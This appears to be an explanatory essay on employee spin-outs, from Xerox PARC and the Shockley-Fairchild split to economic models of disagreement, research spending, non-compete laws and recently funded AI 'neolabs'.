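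What Jobs saw is harder to establish. Living Computers reports that Adele Goldberg, a PARC researcher, said he saw a routine demonstration of working programs and that "what they saw everyone had seen". Michael Hiltzik, who wrote a history of PARC, said in an article carried by ArcaMax that no other story about the lab had so much contradictory testimony.

Tesler, who had worked at PARC on document editing and programming tools, gave part of the demonstration. In an account that Mac History reproduces, he said that the visitors saw only about 1% of what PARC was doing but became so excited that they decided to redesign the Lisa, a computer Apple was already developing. Seven months later he was working at Apple. His account suggests that he was drawn by people who wanted to build what he had been working on, and to do it soon.

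Apple had been developing and testing its own user interfaces before Tesler arrived from PARC in July 1980. He thought he was bringing a great deal of knowledge about interfaces, and didn't learn of Apple's work until after he joined. He later discussed the subject with Chris Espinosa, one of Apple's earliest employees, in a talk published as *Origins of the Apple Human Interface*.

A count of PARC's spin-outs would leave out researchers who left for existing companies. Tesler went to Apple, and Alan Kay, whose group at PARC had written the programming language Smalltalk, also joined Apple some years later. Charles Simonyi, who had written PARC's text editor, went to Microsoft and worked on Word.

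### Chesbrough's four stages

Henry Chesbrough studied 35 organizations that came out of Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998. Xerox changed its policy toward them three times in those years.

At first Xerox left alone the researchers who quit to start companies, and 3Com was founded in this period. Later it began to arrange licensed spin-offs case by case. The founders of SynOptics, a networking company, and Komag, which made computer disks, took much of their laboratory equipment with them and later paid Xerox something for it. SDL, a laser company, had both Xerox and an established laser maker, Spectra-Physics, as shareholders.

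In 1989 Xerox set up an internal venture fund, Xerox Technology Ventures, to invest in promising technology. The fund did well. Lerner estimated that it would have returned $219 million to Xerox after its managers took their share, assuming it had sold its holdings in two of the companies on their first day of public trading. Robert Adams, who ran the fund, put the figure at $300 million. The three managing partners would have received between $55 million and $75 million for six years' work. Xerox ended the arrangement anyway. Chesbrough found this decision hard to understand without taking into account the complaints he had heard off the record.

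Xerox's last policy was to sort technologies by how well they fitted its strategy. John Holusha reported in strategy+business' *Putting Ideas to Work* that the company folded the fund into Xerox New Enterprises in 1996, and that this unit typically provided the first money for each new company, kept 80% of the shares and reserved the rest for the new company's managers. Xerox could buy a company back if its products turned out to fit the main business. The head of one of these companies, InXight, said that some of the ideas it was selling had gone unused at PARC for a decade.

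Chesbrough blames the poorer results of the companies in which Xerox held large stakes on how Xerox managed them, not on the size of its stakes. Companies with more venture investors on their boards did better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. His interviews suggested that this was because companies managed by Xerox looked for uses for their technology close to Xerox's own business, while those under outside investors looked more widely.

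Investors may simply have picked the more promising companies, but comparing Documentum, which the venture fund backed, with Xerox's own XSoft division partly addresses this problem. Documentum sold document-management software, and about a year after it left, Xerox set up XSoft to sell competing software. XSoft earned very little by comparison, and by 1995 Xerox had sold or split off many of XSoft's businesses. Both had access to Xerox's research on documents, so Documentum's success probably owed something to its independence, though one comparison isn't enough to prove it.

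Chesbrough still partly blames Xerox. He thinks the company used spin-offs to withdraw gracefully from fields it considered marginal, and so gave up much of what its research could have earned. Like most historians of PARC, he relied heavily on interviews, but he left out anything a second person could not confirm, and he admitted that some selective memory remained.

His history also shows that Xerox encouraged or financed many of the later departures, so we can't assume that all 35 groups left out of frustration. Someone who left in 1990 with Xerox's money and equipment may have had little to complain about.

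### The laser printer and the copier crisis

Rao argues that Xerox earned billions from PARC's inventions, many times what it had spent on the laboratory. His main evidence is the laser printer. Gary Starkweather had the first one working in November 1971, after moving to PARC from a Xerox laboratory in New York State where his colleagues had treated him as an outcast.

Even this success almost did not happen. Xerox approved the printer as a product and cancelled it three times. It turned down an order from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory because it was for too few machines, and a committee delayed the project for three years in favour of a conventional high-speed printer. Jack Lewis, the executive in charge of printing, kept the work going by ignoring his instructions. The machine went on sale in 1978.

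Rao's figure of billions refers to the printers' sales, not profits. But PARC's budget was only about $1.7 million when some executives tried to close it in the 1970s, so the laser printer could plausibly have paid for it many times over. The usual story of failure is therefore too harsh a judgment of Xerox's decision to open a research laboratory.

The laboratory's overall profit is a much weaker answer to the people who left, because it does not make a researcher stay when the company will not release work he has spent years on. Interpress was a language for the printers that were making Xerox's money, and the success of those printers may have made the company more protective of Interpress.

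Xerox's main business, copiers, was also in crisis. IBM brought out a copier in 1970, and Japanese companies followed with cheaper machines. David Kearns, who became chief executive in 1982, later wrote that Xerox's share of copier installations had fallen from 80% to 13%, and that without changes the company would have had to hold a fire sale and close by 1990. Managers in that position had good reason not to fund a computer that might earn nothing for years.

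The emergency explains what happened to the Alto better than what happened to the Star. Xerox paid for the Star, and Metcalfe thought money was not the problem. In his view, Xerox had been a monopoly for so long that its people, himself included, did not know how to develop a product that could compete. Poor relations between the two sides made things worse. One PARC scientist of the period told Holusha that when researchers thought someone was not worth talking to, they sometimes said so. An executive quoted in a well-known book about PARC compared the lab to a head without a body, because nobody had the job of building a business from its inventions.

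PARC's story is also unusual. Gompers and colleagues studied people who left public companies between 1986 and 1999 to join or found start-ups backed by venture investors. These departures were more common at companies in Silicon Valley and Massachusetts that had themselves begun with venture money. Companies that stuck to one line of business also produced about 19% more of these founders than diversified ones. If the Xerox view held generally, large established companies should instead have lost people mainly to businesses far from their own, because their managers cannot judge those ideas or do not want them. The figures start several years after 3Com and Adobe were founded, and they leave out anyone who founded a company without venture investors. They therefore do not rule out the Xerox view for PARC itself, but they suggest that fewer companies resemble PARC than someone who knows only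 its story would expect.

### Robert Taylor and the exodus to Digital

One group of PARC researchers left for nearly the opposite reason. Taylor had run PARC's Computer Science Laboratory, where much of the Alto and Ethernet work took place. He had come from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which funded computing by finding good people, giving them plenty of money and leaving them alone. It dropped them if they produced nothing in three years. Rao says that Taylor made his researchers build things they could use every day, but Taylor wanted them to decide what to build.

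William Spencer, who took charge of PARC in the early 1980s, wanted to close the gap between research and development. Critics of Xerox had been asking for much the same thing. This aim brought Spencer into conflict with Taylor, whom he forced out in 1983.

In *Bob Taylor*, an interview recorded at Digital's laboratory in Palo Alto, Taylor said that he left Xerox in early September with no idea what he would do next, though he had always advised others never to leave a job before finding another. He considered taking a few months off, but by late November he had joined Digital, which had worked with Xerox on Ethernet, and set up its Systems Research Center.

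Singer and Malkhi write in *The Greek Tragedy of Industrial Computing Research Labs* that about a dozen members of Taylor's old laboratory followed him "in solidarity". They may have disliked Spencer's plans for research, or they may have been loyal to a manager who had hired them and protected them for a decade. The two motives are hard to separate, since Taylor's way of running a laboratory was a large part of why people wanted to work for him. Either way, Xerox's failure to sell their inventions was not why they left. They went on doing research under Taylor at another corporate laboratory.

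Some of their new laboratory's work did reach the public, including AltaVista, an early web search engine. Taylor retired in 1996 and handed over to Roy Levin, who later helped found a Microsoft laboratory in Silicon Valley. Microsoft closed it in September 2014, telling most of the researchers at a meeting called only three hours earlier. Singer and Malkhi regard VMware's research group, where Malkhi then worked, as the fourth in this line of laboratories.

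Geschke and Warnock founded Adobe nine months before Taylor left. They had wanted Xerox to do more with their research, while Taylor thought Xerox was beginning to interfere too much with his. Spencer wanted to link research more closely to product development. That might have suited Metcalfe, who had spent three years watching the Star get no nearer to the market, but it led Taylor and a dozen of his researchers to leave PARC.

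## Shockley and Fairchild, and the theory that disagreement causes departures

The eight employees who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 wanted to get a product to market soon, as Metcalfe later did at Xerox. But Xerox had many inventions it was not selling, while Shockley's company was less than two years old and had little to sell. The eight disagreed with William Shockley over what to make first and found him very hard to work for. Klepper and Thompson use the case to support their theory that disagreements inside firms cause spin-outs.

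### From the transistor to the four-layer diode

Shockley led transistor research at Bell Labs, but by 1954 the company had passed him over for higher positions and he was looking for something else. In March 1955 he heard that two Bell Labs scientists had made a silicon transistor by diffusion (Michael Riordan, The Electrochemical Society Interface, 2007). In diffusion, silicon is heated in a furnace while small amounts of other elements soak into its surface and form thin layers. Most manufacturers still made transistors from germanium. That September Arnold Beckman, a friend who ran a scientific instruments company, agreed to set up a division for Shockley in California. Its stated purposes included finding automatic ways to make diffused transistors.

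Shockley tried to hire his old colleagues, but they did not want to leave Bell Labs or New Jersey. He recruited younger scientists instead. Of the eight who later left, only Robert Noyce had much experience with semiconductors, the materials used in transistors. Gordon Moore, a chemist, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Gordon Moore* (2008) that he had known almost nothing about them when he arrived.

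They learned a lot from Shockley. Beckman had licensed AT&T's transistor patents, so his staff could read some Bell Labs papers before publication. In December 1956 Shockley passed around one that explained how to etch tiny openings in a layer of oxide on the silicon, so that other elements could enter the silicon only there. Chip makers later relied on this technique.

By 1957 Shockley's staff had begun to resent him. He investigated the backgrounds of a few employees, and many others overheard him viciously berating one of them.

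Shockley had also lost interest in the transistor he had hired his staff to make. He preferred the four-layer diode, a switch he had conceived at Bell Labs. It blocked current until the voltage reached a certain level and then suddenly let it flow. He hoped to sell it for telephone exchanges, and one diode could replace three transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Valley's first silicon spin-out*.

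The diode was extremely difficult to make. Workers had to polish the two sides of a silicon wafer until they were exactly parallel, then diffuse other elements into both sides at once. If the elements diffused unevenly, the diodes switched on at different voltages.

Noyce, Moore and others wanted to start with the simpler three-layer transistor, sell it, and attempt the diode later. Shockley instead gave the diode more and more of the company's resources and set up a separate group to work on it, mostly in secret. This angered the people he left out. Moore objected on commercial grounds, saying that the two devices needed essentially the same manufacturing technology, but the transistor had many uses and the diode had at best a few.

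People who worked there sometimes describe this as a dispute between research and development. *The Rise of Silicon Valley* (Weissberger, 2006) summarizes a panel at which Jay Last, one of the eight, said Shockley was so caught up in research that he sometimes neglected to get products out. Last said the eight wanted to make the transistors they had signed up to make.

But the diode was a product too, and Shockley had a risky business plan for it. Hans Queisser, who joined the company in 1959, told the same panel that Shockley did not find the transistor much of a challenge, whereas he would have been the only person in the world making the diode reliably and cheaply. The eight preferred the transistor because they could make and sell it sooner. Noyce thought no market was ready for the diode, and he recalled in ETHW's *Oral-History:Robert N. Noyce* that Fairchild decided not to make diodes.

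### The appeal to Beckman

In mid-May 1957 Beckman came to discuss the company's problems and asked Shockley to control expenses. Shockley shouted, "I can take this group and get support any place else!" and stomped out, but nobody followed him.

The eight went to Beckman that month and told him they could no longer work under Shockley, according to PBS's *The Traitorous Eight Traitorously Leave Shockley Semiconductor* (1999). Beckman agreed to hire a new manager and to keep Shockley as director with much less power. Two months later he changed his mind because he realized how badly this would damage Shockley's career. He still planned to hire a manager, but Shockley would keep full authority.

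They resigned on 18 September. Within days they signed a $1.38 million agreement with Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a defense contractor on Long Island, to start Fairchild Semiconductor. An investment bank brokered the deal.

Last said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jay Last* (2007) that most of the eight had decided individually to leave before they thought of going as a group. Moore recalled in the Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Gordon E. Moore and Jay T. Last* (2006) that a ninth colleague, David Allison, would have joined them if he had come to a meeting at Moore's house, but he was in Canada on business.

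The researchers had asked Beckman to replace Shockley as manager but not to change the product, so his behavior probably mattered at least as much as the diode. But a new manager might well have gone back to the transistor, so the two complaints are hard to separate.

At Fairchild the eight began work on transistors immediately, starting on 1 October in Last's apartment. By 6 November they were discussing which products to make. Their first customer, IBM, needed transistors for a new bomber's onboard computer, and they delivered the first ones in August 1958. Fairchild had more than $500,000 in sales that year and made a profit. Shockley's company never made a profit, and Beckman sold it in 1960, according to the Computer History Museum's *1956*.

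These results make the eight look right, but they were also lucky. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a few weeks after they resigned, and the space race increased demand for silicon transistors. The eight also didn't know much about production. Moore at first planned for about a dozen furnaces, half of them for development. Then Ed Baldwin, whom they had hired to manage the company, told them they needed a 100,000-square-foot building, about seven times the size of theirs.

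### Fairchild's own departures

Fairchild became one of the two leading companies in its industry, along with Texas Instruments, and then lost people much as Shockley had. Klepper and Thompson count 24 spin-outs from Fairchild. They also list the 13 leading semiconductor spin-outs in Silicon Valley up to 1986 and give the causes of each.

| Spin-out | Parent | Year | Causes given |
|---|---|---|---|
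| Fairchild | Shockley | 1957 | Strategic disagreement over silicon transistors; management conflict |
| Amelco | Fairchild | 1961 | Strategic disagreement over integrated circuits |
| Signetics | Fairchild | 1961 | Strategic disagreement over integrated circuits |
| Electronic Arrays | GME | 1967 | Management conflict after a takeover from outside the industry |
| Intersil | Union Carbide | 1967 | Stock options; management conflict with a parent in another industry |
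| National | Fairchild | 1967 | Stock options; management conflict with a parent in another industry |
| Intel | Fairchild | 1968 | Management conflict; technical frustration |
| AMD | Fairchild | 1969 | Management conflict after the hiring of an outside chief executive |
| Zilog | Intel | 1974 | Personal tensions |
| VLSI | Synertek | 1979 | Management conflict after a takeover from outside the industry |
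| LSI Logic | Fairchild | 1980 | Management conflict after a takeover from outside the industry |
| Linear | National | 1981 | Strategic disagreement over analog circuits |
| Cypress | AMD | 1982 | Strategic disagreement over CMOS, a type of chip |

Management conflict appears in eight of the 13 cases and strategic disagreement in five. Fairchild had both, and Zilog had neither. In six of the eight management conflicts, the people in charge came from another company or industry.

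None of the 13 founders left because the parent company had given up basic research. This differs from Bell Labs, but the table was unlikely to include such a departure because it lists only chip companies, and a physicist who wants to keep studying electrons does not usually start one.

The two earliest Fairchild spin-outs in the table, Amelco and Signetics, came out of a disagreement over the integrated circuit, which puts several transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. In January 1959 Noyce worked out how to build one, using a manufacturing method that Jean Hoerni, another of the eight, had devised. Last then led the group that produced the first integrated circuits, but Moore, the head of research, did not recognize their potential. In 1961 Last and Hoerni left to set up Teledyne's semiconductor division, which became Amelco, and another group left to found Signetics.

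Seven years later Moore left with a similar complaint. Fairchild Camera had bought the company outright, and Moore and Noyce had grown frustrated with the distant owner and with Fairchild's inability to turn new products into sales. One weekend in May 1968 they decided to leave, according to Chip History's *Intel's Founding*. At Intel, Moore recalled, each engineer got a book of purchase orders and could buy equipment directly from a salesman, and one bought some off the floor of a trade show. The engineers had about five months to turn an essentially empty building into a working factory, and they barely finished in time.

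Fairchild then hired Lester Hogan from Motorola to turn the company around. Jerry Sanders, the head of marketing, clashed with him and left to found AMD in 1969. Another company later bought Fairchild. Fairchild's chief executive, Wilf Corrigan, disagreed with the new owner's direction and founded LSI Logic.

### A model of disagreement

Klepper and Thompson begin their model with a group of managers who are trying to find the best strategy for their firm. The best strategy is a number, θ (theta), and nobody knows what it is. The firm chooses a strategy x, and its value is then

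A − (x − θ)²

where A is what the firm would be worth if it had chosen perfectly. Because the error is squared, a small mistake costs little, and a mistake twice as large costs four times as much.

Each manager gathers evidence and forms an estimate of θ. The firm then adopts an average of these estimates, weighted by each manager's influence. The weights add up to 1.

A manager whose estimate differs from x believes the firm is losing value equal to the square of the difference. She could follow her estimate exactly in a company of her own, but founding it would cost k, which depends partly on investors and the law. She leaves when the squared difference reaches k. Her uncertainty about θ does not affect the decision, because she would be just as uncertain in the new firm.

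Suppose she believes the best strategy is 10, her colleagues all believe it is 4, and k is 15. If her weight is 0.25, the firm chooses

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5

The difference between her estimate and the firm's choice is 4.5, and its square is 20.25. This is more than 15, so she leaves.

If her weight is 0.5, the firm chooses 7. The difference is now 3 and its square is 9, so she stays, although she and her colleagues disagree as much as before. She would stay at any weight above about 0.35, but if k fell to 8, even a weight of 0.5 would not be enough.

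In this example, someone who thinks the firm is wrong may stay if the firm gives her more say or if she would lose more by leaving. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor predictor of who will leave.

Klepper and Thompson simplify their model by ignoring the possibility that a manager might wait to see whether her colleagues come to agree with her, because the mathematics of waiting is very hard. They also assume that managers report their estimates honestly and that the new firm does not hurt the old one by competing with it.

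### Why colleagues who talk can still disagree

The model assumes that people who work together and talk to each other can still hold different views, which is hard to justify. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that rational people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing if they start with the same beliefs and understand how reliable each other's evidence is.

If a sensible colleague studies a question and reaches a different answer from yours, her answer is evidence, because it reflects things she has seen and you have not. You should therefore each move toward the other's view. Later work showed that, under general conditions, people who keep telling each other their estimates end up with the same one.

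In their earlier version, Thompson and Klepper got around this by assuming a small amount of irrationality, which they called solipsism, but some of the predictions did not fit the data. In the 2009 version, some firms have one manager who is better informed than the rest and keeps receiving better evidence. Only she knows this, so she gives her own evidence more weight, while her colleagues weigh everyone's equally.

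A simple example is a firm with only two managers, a woman and a man, who start with no view about the best strategy. Her evidence suggests 20, and his suggests 10. Hers is four times as precise, but he thinks they are equally reliable. He takes the simple average and gets 15, while she gives her evidence four-fifths of the weight and gets 18. They have shared all their evidence but still disagree about the strategy because they disagree about how good her evidence is.

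In this model, a firm produces a spin-out only if it has such a person and she doesn't make all the decisions.

Under this assumption, the person who leaves is better informed than those who stay, so the firm she starts will usually do well. Klepper and Thompson admit that this result is "virtually built into the model". The model therefore can't be used to argue that people who leave tend to be right. Someone who overrates her own evidence would also disagree with her colleagues and leave, and others in the firm might not be able to tell her from someone who is better informed.

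### Five patterns in the data

Klepper and Thompson compared the model with five patterns that studies had found in several industries:

- The chance that a firm produces a spin-out rises until it is about 14 years old and then falls.
- It is higher around the time of a takeover or a change of chief executive, especially if the new owner or chief executive comes from outside.
- Better-performing firms produce more spin-outs.
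- Better-performing firms also produce better-performing spin-outs.
- Spin-outs do better than other new companies, and at least as well as established firms that enter from another industry.

There are exceptions. The age pattern does not appear in disk drives or tires. In biotechnology and semiconductors, only takeovers by firms from other industries increased the number of spin-outs. Successful laser companies did not have better spin-outs than unsuccessful ones.

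The model can produce all five patterns. In a young firm, managers have little evidence, so their estimates stay close to their shared starting point. In an old firm, they have so much evidence that their estimates converge again. Disagreements are therefore widest in middle-aged firms. This works only if the best strategy stays the same for decades, which Klepper and Thompson call a limiting feature of the model.

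A takeover may reduce a manager's influence. In the example above, she would stay with a weight of 0.5 but leave at once if a new owner cut it to 0.25. A takeover can also change which strategy is best and so restart the argument.

The third and fourth patterns come from the unusually well-informed manager. Her evidence improves the firm's decisions while she is there. She is also the person most likely to leave, and when she does, she improves the new firm's decisions.

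The model also fits two patterns in the histories that seem to conflict. Better firms produce more spin-outs, yet most of the spin-outs from Fairchild and Olds Motor Works, an early carmaker, came while those firms were in decline. In the model, a firm is most likely to lose its dissident when misleading evidence has led the other managers away from the best strategy. At that point it is doing worse than similar firms that have kept everyone, even if it did very well earlier.

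The model explains many patterns with one simple idea. But Klepper and Thompson knew those patterns before they built it, so the fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Other theories can also explain some of the patterns. For example, employees may learn more at better firms, which would explain why those firms have more and better spin-outs.

Such learning would not explain the effect of takeovers, which is probably the best statistical evidence that disagreement causes departures. But money may be involved even here. Questek, one of the laser companies in the study, began after a takeover because the American president of the parent was unhappy with his compensation from the sale.

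### Lasers, disk drives and biotechnology

The case histories of laser companies fit the theory better. Thompson and Klepper count 69 laser spin-outs between 1961 and 1994, and discuss one for each of the eight main types of laser. In five of the eight, the parent company had decided not to pursue something the founders had worked on there, and they left to develop it.

Uniphase is a good example. Its parent, Spectra-Physics, made lasers for scanners and had considered several ways to improve them, including making them much smaller. The company decided against smaller lasers, but a research manager who had worked on the idea thought it had more promise. He left in 1981 with an engineer to start Uniphase, and a marketing manager from another firm joined them. Their small lasers led to hand-held scanners.

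At Coherent, another laser company, engineers gave up on a ceramic tube because it was too difficult to manufacture. When the company ignored one engineer's suggested solution, he left with two colleagues to try it. Candela declined to sell a smaller, cheaper laser it had been developing, even though its co-founder and chief executive wanted to, so he bought the research division and started Cynosure.

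In these cases everyone had seen the same experiments and drawn different conclusions about what was worth building, and the employees had not kept their discoveries secret. *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship* (Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee, 2018) also points out that employees often tell their employers about an idea and leave when the firm is not interested, which counts against the older theories in which employees hide what they have found. The paper is not wholly independent support, however, because some of the evidence it cites is Klepper's.

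Spin-outs made up 26% of the 153 companies that entered the disk drive industry between 1977 and 1997, and they pioneered all five major designs that made drives smaller. This fits Christensen's account of engineers who left after their employers dropped the smaller drives, although King and Tucci's figures suggest such cases were not typical.

A study of biotechnology companies in San Diego found that most spin-outs there developed technologies that their parent companies had declined to pursue, and that 40% of the spin-outs got some of their money from those parents. A firm may therefore refuse to develop an idea itself and still help someone else do so, in which case "disagreement" may be too strong a word.

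### Leaving to continue the old plan

In most of these stories the employee has a new idea and the firm is attached to an old one. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, developed a model in which the reverse can also happen. A firm uses one technology and is considering switching to another whose value is unknown. Some managers may leave because they want to switch and the firm does not. Others may leave because the firm does switch, and they disagree strongly enough to pay for a new company where they can keep using the old technology.

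Omnichrome, one of the laser companies, was a spin-out of the second kind. After an internal dispute, Xerox stopped working on a certain type of laser, and some of its technical employees left to continue making it.

The founding of Fairchild Semiconductor also fits this description better than the usual one, in which eight innovators left a stubborn boss who was holding them back. Shockley had hired the eight to develop silicon transistors, but then wanted to switch to something newer and harder. They left so that they could finish the original work.

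The same reasoning partly applies to Bell Labs, where the physicists wanted to continue work that the company was abandoning. But Thompson and Chen's model is about managers who start companies, and most of the physicists moved to universities. They could continue their work there without raising money for a business, so their decision depended much less on the cost of founding one.

### How much the theory explains

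Klepper and Thompson use "disagreement" for nearly any serious quarrel. Their semiconductor cases include personal tensions and complaints about stock options. Their car industry cases include two companies that began with a dispute over patents, and three founded by men whose own firms had forced them out. Their model is much narrower. It describes managers who choose to leave because they disagree about the best strategy.

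If we count only disputes over what to build, the theory fits five of the 13 semiconductor spin-outs, or six if Intel's "technical frustration" was such a dispute. Charles Sporck, who left Fairchild for National partly over stock options, might have stayed for better ones without changing his views. A useful test is whether the person would have stayed if the firm had adopted their plan. The eight who left Shockley might have stayed if the firm had also replaced their manager. Sanders, who clashed with a newly hired chief executive, is harder to judge.

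The 13 are also only the leading companies. Fairchild, National and Intel together produced 39 spin-outs, and only eight of those are in the table. The founders of the other 31 may also have left over strategy, but they may equally have wanted more money or a company of their own.

None of these studies measured disagreement directly. The statistics cover takeovers, ages and performance, and the case histories describe people who left. Judging how much disagreement matters would also require evidence about managers who disagreed just as strongly but stayed. The model implies that there should be many of them, who stayed because they had enough influence or could not afford to leave.

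Even Shockley Semiconductor, the first case in the table, fits the model only in part. The rule about leaving works well enough. Shockley made the decisions, so the others each had a weight close to zero and felt the full difference between their plan and his. But the model attributes disagreement to one well-informed person whose colleagues do not recognize how much she knows. At Shockley's company, everybody recognized that he was the best-informed physicist, but a large part of his senior staff thought he was wrong about what would sell.

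The managers in the model also all want to make the firm as valuable as possible, and disagree only about how to do it. That reasonably describes people arguing about transistors or lasers, and it may describe part of the dispute that led to Anthropic's founding. It does not describe an employee who thinks the firm should accept a lower value because its work endangers other people. Giving her more influence might still persuade her to stay, but better evidence about what would make the firm most valuable probably would not.

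## Money, law and opportunity as the cause of departures

In Klepper and Thompson's model, a manager leaves when she disagrees with her firm strongly enough to justify the cost of founding another. Their case histories are mostly about the disagreement, but the cost may matter more. Researchers complain about their employers in good years and bad, so complaints alone can't explain why many people leave in one year and few in another. Something else must have changed, such as the money investors offer, the pay at rival companies, or the law on who may leave for a competitor.

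The founding of Fairchild Semiconductor partly fits this view. The eight founders might well have gone to different companies if an investment bank had not found someone to fund them as a group.

### Research spending and new companies

Babina and Howell (2018), in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, used American census records from 1990 to 2008 to study what happens when a company spends more on research. They followed employees of listed companies for three years and counted as founders those who, at the end, were among the five best-paid people at a company that had not existed at the start. This definition includes some early employees as well as owners.

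About 1.3% of employees became founders in this sense. When a company doubled its research spending, the rate rose by 8.4%, so a company with 1,000 employees would produce about 14 founders instead of 13. Babina and Howell found no measurable effect on how many people stayed, moved to established companies or stopped working. They compared years of higher and lower spending within each company, so the result does not simply reflect differences between companies.

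A new technology could produce the same pattern even if research spending had no effect on departures. Companies might spend more to pursue it while some of their employees left to pursue it themselves. Babina and Howell therefore used changes in spending that came from tax credits and had nothing to do with technology.

A research tax credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill, so a more generous credit makes research cheaper. The federal credit depends on a company's history, including its age and past sales, so its value changes differently across companies. States also set their own credits and change them at different times. Babina and Howell estimated how much these changes affected each company's research spending, then tested whether the resulting changes in spending predicted departures.

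This method assumes that the credits affect departures only through the employer's research. That is plausible because most start-ups have no taxable income and so gain little from a credit. The estimated effect was about five times larger than in the simple comparison. One possible reason is that credits pay for research further from the company's main business, and managers care less about keeping the results of that research. Babina and Howell preferred the smaller estimate and acknowledged that using tax credits cannot establish causation the way a randomized experiment would.

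The start-ups that followed higher research spending were riskier than most. When a company doubled its research spending, its former employees' start-ups were 35% more likely to get venture capital, though only 2% of all the start-ups in the study did. They paid higher wages and were more likely to be in high technology, but they were also more likely to fail or be bought within five years. They were less likely to be in the parent company's industry. In 2006, for example, two Google employees left to found WeatherBill, which used what they had learned about artificial intelligence to price insurance for farmers.

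Babina and Howell think research produces ideas the company has little use for, and that employees take some of these elsewhere. This explanation fits the finding that companies that obtained more patents did not produce more founders, since companies tend to patent the ideas they want to keep.

The companies with the deepest research cuts produced fewer founders, which counts against the idea that people start companies mainly because their employer has stopped funding their work. The finding is consistent with what happened at Bell Labs, where most of the physicists who lost their funding went to universities.

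Still, the census records do not show why employees left. An employee whose company has no use for her idea may leave on good terms or after a long argument, and Babina and Howell would count both departures the same way. Their data also cover only 31 states and leave out California and Massachusetts, where many of the best-known spin-outs began.

### Which companies produce founders

Gompers and colleagues contrast the Xerox view with the "Fairchild view", in which people learn how to start a company by working at a young one, where they also meet investors, suppliers and customers. Listed companies in Silicon Valley produced almost 38% more venture-backed start-ups than similar companies outside Silicon Valley and Massachusetts. Companies that had once been venture-backed produced about a quarter more than those that had not.

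*Water Cooler Entrepreneurship* (Wallskog, 2024), a study of millions of American workers, similarly found that people were more likely to start a business after working with colleagues who had previously led young firms.

Gompers and colleagues also found that a company produced more founders when its sales were growing more slowly than usual. They suggest that people stay at a fast-growing company because they expect to gain more there, and perhaps to develop their ideas inside it. But slow growth also frustrates people. Moore and Noyce left Fairchild in 1968 partly because it could not turn new products into sales, so the finding could also fit the explanation that people leave because of grievances.

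The number of founders and first executives joining venture-backed companies in one dataset rose from 483 in 1986 to 1,717 in 1999, as the venture capital industry grew. This rise does not establish that money draws people out of their jobs, because the data include only people who joined venture-backed companies. Their number would have risen with the supply of venture capital even if no more people had left their employers.

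### Non-compete clauses

Shockley Semiconductor, Fairchild and Xerox PARC were all in California, where courts do not enforce non-compete clauses. If a court could have kept the eight who left Shockley from making transistors for a year, Fairchild Camera would have had much less reason to fund them.

In a 2003 study of American biotechnology, Toby Stuart and Olav Sorenson found that more new firms appeared near a biotechnology company after it went public or was bought by a company from another industry. Both events can turn employees' shares into cash. The effect was weaker in states that enforced non-compete agreements, which suggests that employees with enough money to start a company may still be held back by the law.

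Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025), in *Born Different*, studied 63,561 American firms that first applied for a patent between 1981 and 1999. They called a firm a spin-out if an inventor on its earliest patents had previously patented at another firm, and 28% qualified. This definition is broader than most because the inventor may have been an early employee rather than a founder. They also scored each state on how strictly it enforced non-competes. Each additional point of strictness was associated with roughly 4% lower odds that a firm would produce a spin-out.

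Babina and Howell, by contrast, found that research spending had about the same effect on the founding of start-ups whether states enforced non-competes strictly or leniently. The two results are compatible, because many of Babina and Howell's start-ups were in a different industry from the parent company, where a non-compete would often not apply. Baslandze and Vardishvili tracked inventors who had patented again, many of whom had probably stayed in the same field. Babina and Howell also had no data from California.

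Baslandze and Vardishvili also built a model of the economy in which research managers choose how hard to work at leaving. A manager who puts effort a into preparing a spin-out pays a cost of

c × a² / (2n)

where c is a constant and n is her employer's technological lead. The cost falls as the lead grows, because people at leading companies have better knowledge, contacts and access to money. Suppose she would gain G by running her own company instead of staying, and F is the average cost that a non-compete imposes on people who leave. Her best choice is then

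a = n × (G − F) / c

If G is 10 and F is 2, the difference is 8. A stricter law that raised F to 6 would reduce the difference to 4 and halve her effort. In this model, people leave because they expect to be better off, not because they have quarrelled with a boss or lost a budget.

When Baslandze and Vardishvili fitted the model to American data, spin-outs accounted for 37% of productivity growth. In the model, abolishing non-competes raised the growth rate by 0.10 percentage points where enforcement was at the American average, and by up to 0.28 points where it was as strict as in Florida. These figures allow for the harm that departures do to the old employers. They are only as reliable as the model, but they show that a theory that leaves out grievances can reproduce much of what we know about spin-outs.

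The law better explains where people start companies than when they start them. California's rule was the same when the eight left Shockley in 1957 as when Warnock and Geschke left Xerox in 1982, so it cannot explain why either group left when it did. It also cannot explain recent changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both in San Francisco.

### Investors who pay for research

An AI researcher can now raise hundreds of millions of dollars for research with no product in view, which the physicists who left Bell Labs could not do.

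In January 2026, investors including Google's venture arm put $180 million into Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that wants to train AI models in a new way. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that the laboratory's founder, Ben Spector, was a 25-year-old PhD student with no idea for a hit product and no near-term plans to make money. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that the company raised another $1 billion later that year while still selling nothing.

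Such companies, known as neolabs, are recent, privately funded AI laboratories, usually founded by researchers from large companies and often without a product. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh (2026) reported in October that The Economist had counted 29 neolabs founded over two years. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial.

Other counts are much higher. The investment firm Leonis Capital found 119, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese article based on the firm's report. *The rise of the neolab*, by another investor, Radical Ventures, gives a figure in between.

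| Who counted | Neolabs | Money raised | Period | Average per neolab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 29 | $23 billion | two years | $0.79 billion |
| Radical Ventures | more than 40 | $40 billion | three years | up to $1 billion |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion | since 2024 | $0.79 billion |

The Economist and Leonis Capital arrive at the same average, so their totals differ because Leonis counts four times as many companies. Both investors have an interest in presenting neolabs as an important new kind of company. None of these figures measures departures from large companies, and Spector, for example, took leave from Stanford.

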